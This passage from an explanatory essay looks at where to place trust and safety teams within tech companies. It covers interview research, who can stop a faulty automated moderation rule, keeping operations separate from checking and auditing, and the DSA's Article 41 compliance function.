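Shulruff and Menking's interviewees felt responsible for serious harm but often lacked the power to prevent it. They said some colleagues saw them as a cost or as blocking new products. As companies relied more on automation, outside vendors and regulatory compliance, trust and safety teams could lose autonomy and find it harder to try new solutions.

The teams also depended on other departments. One interviewee, Josh, recalled that around 2014 or 2015 his team removed Islamic State execution videos one at a time while users kept re-uploading them. He thought even a thousand people couldn't have caught them all. The team had to ask engineers to build a tool that would find and remove every copy.

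Many of the skills that interviewees valued helped them cope with this dependence on other departments. They spent a lot of time translating between groups with different priorities, and one manager looked for diplomacy when hiring. Diplomacy helps, but a team that has to persuade another department every time it finds a fault will sometimes fail.

The researchers recruited people at events and through other interviewees. All but two of the 47 people interviewed still worked in the technology industry, so people who had left it in frustration were probably under-represented. The interviews ended in summer 2024 and don't cover the changes that generative AI brought.

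A smaller 2025 study by Moran and colleagues reached similar conclusions from interviews with 20 professionals from games companies, marketplaces and AI platforms after the lay-offs of 2022 and 2023. According to Shulruff and Menking's summary, the difficulties included the weight of responsibility, dependence on other teams, and policy wording that didn't fit real cases. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, quotes one participant who suspected that companies were testing how little moderation they could get away with around elections, and another who still hoped to win the business argument and called the work "a profit enabler".

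Jackson doubts that argument, pointing out that Meta's share price reached a record high after the company loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025. The price may have risen for other reasons, such as Meta's plans for AI, so this is weak evidence that the looser rules helped. But it does suggest that a trust and safety team can't count on investors to support it.

Researchers disagree about whether trust and safety staff serve users or their companies. In an earlier study based on 64 interviews and observation of a cross-company group, Graham Denyer Willis argued that they mainly protect their companies. Shulruff and Menking found that their most common motive was to protect users. Both could be right, since people may sincerely want to protect users while their employer rewards them for protecting the company. In that case, who sets their targets and pay matters a great deal.

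### Five places to put the team

| Placement | What the team learns first | What it can usually do itself | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Appeals, queues, reviewers' complaints | Send posts to people | Managers want fast, cheap decisions |
| Product and engineering | Logs, model changes, planned launches | Change or switch off a system | The department built the system it is judging |
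| Policy | Disputed cases and planned rule changes | Rewrite a rule | Staff may blame enforcement for a badly written rule |
| Legal or compliance | Regulators' questions, lawsuits, audit results | Warn senior management | Its job is to protect the company from legal risk |
| Embedded in product teams | Designs for new features | Influence a design before launch | The product manager wants to launch on time |

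These arrangements are typical, but a company can change any of them, for instance by giving operations staff the power to switch off a system.

When the operations team also handles quality assurance, as in TSPA's standard pattern, the people who check decisions have quick access to reviewers and appeals. But the manager who must clear the queue on time also decides how much time staff spend looking for mistakes, and every mistake they find makes that manager's results look worse.

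A trust and safety team can repair faults fastest when it sits in product and engineering. The main argument for putting it there is that it also learns of changes before they reach users. The risk is that its manager may have promised executives a certain level of automation, and would have to break that promise if a test went badly.

Policy staff are best placed to decide whether a removal was right, but they often have to ask another team for data. They may also face political pressure. TSPA lists public policy managers among the typical content policy roles, and public policy teams manage relations with governments. A manager who needs a minister's cooperation may be reluctant to report that the company wrongly left up the minister's post.

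A legal or compliance department has more influence over executives, because executives can't easily ignore a possible fine. But a decision can comply with the law and still be a bad one. Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving?* (2025) quotes an argument by Citron and Waldman that compliance staff try to comply with the law rather than make a platform safer, which encourages "creative lawyering and avoidance". Jackson mentions a related worry that companies will focus on the problems regulators can measure.

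Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the DSA and warns that trust and safety could come to resemble human resources, a department that claims to help people but mostly protects the company. Yet workers told Platformer that new laws had finally forced their companies to address child safety. Tech Policy Press doubts that compliance is to blame for recent failures, because Meta's chief executive chose to loosen the company's hate speech rules. The law didn't require that choice, and a team without legal backing would have had even less chance of resisting it.

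Embedded staff work inside each product team. They hear about a feature while it is still being designed and is easy to change. But if the product manager writes their performance reviews, embedded staff have a strong reason not to delay a launch. One solution is to keep them in the product team but have them report to a central head of trust and safety, who decides their pay and promotion.

None of the interview studies compares error rates by where the team sits in the company, so arguments for any placement rely on reasoning about incentives and on what staff say about their jobs.

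### Who can stop a system that is wrongly removing posts

The bug from the monitoring example shows how much the team's placement could matter. It raised one rule's daily removals from 600 to 1,500, of which 960 were wrong. Each hour it runs adds about 38 wrongful removals. If it starts at 8pm on a Saturday, it adds about 38 if the company stops the rule at 9pm, but about 1,400 if everyone waits until 10am on Monday.

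If the team is in operations, the night shift manager can see the appeals arriving. She can read 20 of the removed posts in about 12 minutes, and would find about 13 mistakes instead of the usual two. If she has a switch for the rule, she can turn the rule off and stop the mistakes; otherwise she has to reach an engineer.

If the team sits in product and engineering, someone on call can stop an automated moderation rule in minutes. But a jump in removals could mean either that the rule is faulty or that it is correctly catching a large spam campaign. An engineer who doesn't know the policy, or can't read the language of the removed content, may leave the rule running until a specialist is available.

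A policy specialist would recognise the mistakes at once but would normally need an engineer to fix them. Working alone, the specialist can only rewrite the rule, which wouldn't repair a bug.

Legal and compliance staff would probably be the last to hear about a bug, perhaps from a complaint days later. Their access to senior management is much more useful when a fault has lasted for months and the engineers refuse to fix it.

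An embedded analyst could be the fastest, because she can judge the posts and knows the engineer who runs the system. But she may not be working on a Saturday night, and few companies could afford an analyst on duty for every product. Her product manager might also ask her to wait for more evidence.

The simplest option is to let the people already on duty around the clock, usually operations, switch the rule off. The team that measures errors should agree the trigger in advance, such as ten wrong removals in a sample of 20, and approve turning the rule back on. While the rule is off, reviewers have 15 extra hours of work a day, which causes delays. If those delays count against the shift manager's targets, she will hesitate to switch the rule off, so the company should leave them out of her results.

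In *Advancing Trust & Safety*, a report for the children's rights charity 5Rights, Evans (2025) argues that trust and safety staff should have a mandate to modify, delay, halt or withdraw products, features and AI systems if the company hasn't sufficiently reduced the safety risks. Evans, who used to work at TikTok, drew on testimony from current and former professionals. She also recommends that the team report directly to the chief executive and that the company keep written records of the team's advice, including any warnings that executives ignore.

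Written records seem especially worthwhile because they cost almost nothing and make it harder for executives to claim later that nobody warned them.

A mandate based only on safety could make it harder to justify stopping a faulty moderation system, because stopping it also lets harmful posts through. In the example, switching off the rule without human review would leave 540 violations online each day. A company should therefore define the mandate to cover wrongful removals as well as missed violations, so that nobody on duty has to argue about whether an over-strict system counts as a safety risk.

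Direct access to the chief executive also has limits. According to Jackson, Mark Zuckerberg told Donald Trump in a 2020 call, "I have a staff problem", referring to employees who wanted Facebook to act on one of Trump's posts. The employees had got his attention, but two years later the company laid off many of them. In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, several workers said they lacked the leverage to change their companies' positions.

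### Running, checking and auditing

Running the moderation system means operating the models, setting the thresholds and clearing the queues. Checking it means maintaining the reference set, drawing the samples and estimating the error rates. Someone else should audit those checks by relabelling some of the samples and confirming that the published figures follow from the data. The people who do these three jobs shouldn't all report to the same manager.

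Suppose they do, and the manager gets a bonus if precision is above 90%. The checkers find 46 mistakes in 400 removals, so precision is 88.5%. The manager asks them to recheck the 46, and they decide that seven were borderline and the system was right. Precision is now 90.3%. Nobody has lied, and each of the seven decisions may be defensible, but the checkers didn't recheck the 354 removals they had marked as correct, some of which were probably borderline too.

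An auditor with access to the original labels would see seven changes, all in the system's favour. If changes were equally likely in either direction, all seven would favour the system less than 1% of the time. The auditor could then ask experts who don't know the original labels to re-examine borderline cases of both kinds. This request would be awkward if the auditor reported to the same manager.

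People in the three jobs need regular contact, because checkers have to know about model changes and engineers need to see the mistakes. But the manager who runs the system shouldn't be able to set the checkers' pay, change their labels or stop them from publishing a bad result inside the company. Evans recommends separate but equivalent pay and incentive schemes for trust and safety staff. A checker's bonus would then be as large as an engineer's but wouldn't depend on growth or automation.

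An audit team that is separate from the product team may misunderstand the product, and engineers who see the auditors as police may tell them as little as possible. Moving people between the two teams every year or two would help, as long as nobody audits their own earlier work.

### The design in Article 41

EU law already requires part of this separation for very large platforms and search engines. Article 41 of the DSA, reproduced by Prighter, requires each of them to have a compliance function that is independent of its operational functions. That function must have access to the company's top management body and enough authority, stature and resources to monitor whether the company obeys the Act.

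*DSA Recital 99*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the head of compliance should report directly to management, including about possible breaches. Compliance officers should also have the knowledge and experience to put measures into practice. The company can't remove the head of compliance without the management body's approval, so an executive such as the head of engineering can't do it alone.

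The compliance function is well placed to audit the checks. If the checkers report a moderation error rate, it can ask how they calculated it and take any objection directly to the company's leadership. It also organises the yearly independent audit, so it has a practical reason to find weaknesses before the outside auditors do.

But the function can legally consist of one person. A single officer at a service with 9,000 removals a day would have to trust most of the figures from other departments. The officer should at least be able to draw samples directly from the logs and have outside experts label them. Relabelling 100 removals a month would take about an hour and would soon show whether the company's precision figure was badly wrong.

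Article 41 also gives the compliance function no power of its own to switch off a moderation system. The function can warn the management body, which then decides. That is too slow for a bug that appears on a Saturday night, so a company still needs someone on duty who can turn the system off. The function is also independent of operations but not of the company, since the people who receive its warnings are responsible for profits too.

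### What a small company can do

Article 41 doesn't apply to small companies, and most of them couldn't staff three departments. TSPA notes that employees at small companies often perform several roles. Few of these companies could match the salary that Anthropic offers its engineers.

A big advantage of small platforms is that people can quickly take over from the software. Suppose a small forum has 10,000 posts a day and the same error rates as the running example. Its system would remove 90 posts a day, and one person could review all of them in under an hour. Anyone on duty can therefore switch off automatic removal without creating a backlog. If the forum rents its system from a vendor, the contract should let the forum switch off automatic removal, give it access to the logs, and require the vendor to give notice before changing the model.

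Even with only two people, the forum can keep running the system separate from checking it. One person adjusts the system, and once a month the other labels 100 random removals, which takes about an hour. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the sample can reveal a serious fault but not a small change. The two shouldn't swap jobs every month, because each would be checking changes they had made a few weeks earlier.

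The forum could pay an outside moderator to audit the checks for a day twice a year, or swap audits with another small company. Users' posts contain personal data, so either arrangement needs a proper agreement. The outsider should report to the founder. If the founder also runs the moderation system, an investor or board member should see the results too.

Jackson says vendors and open-source tools such as ROOST can help companies that lack resources and capacity. A small team that uses them might not have to build its own review software, but it would still have to label its own samples.

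Small companies are also good places to learn. Hunsberger recommends them because people there can work across departments and take on new responsibilities as the company grows. Someone who answers appeals, edits the policy prompt and explains bugs to the founder will learn most of the skills in the first table within a year or two.
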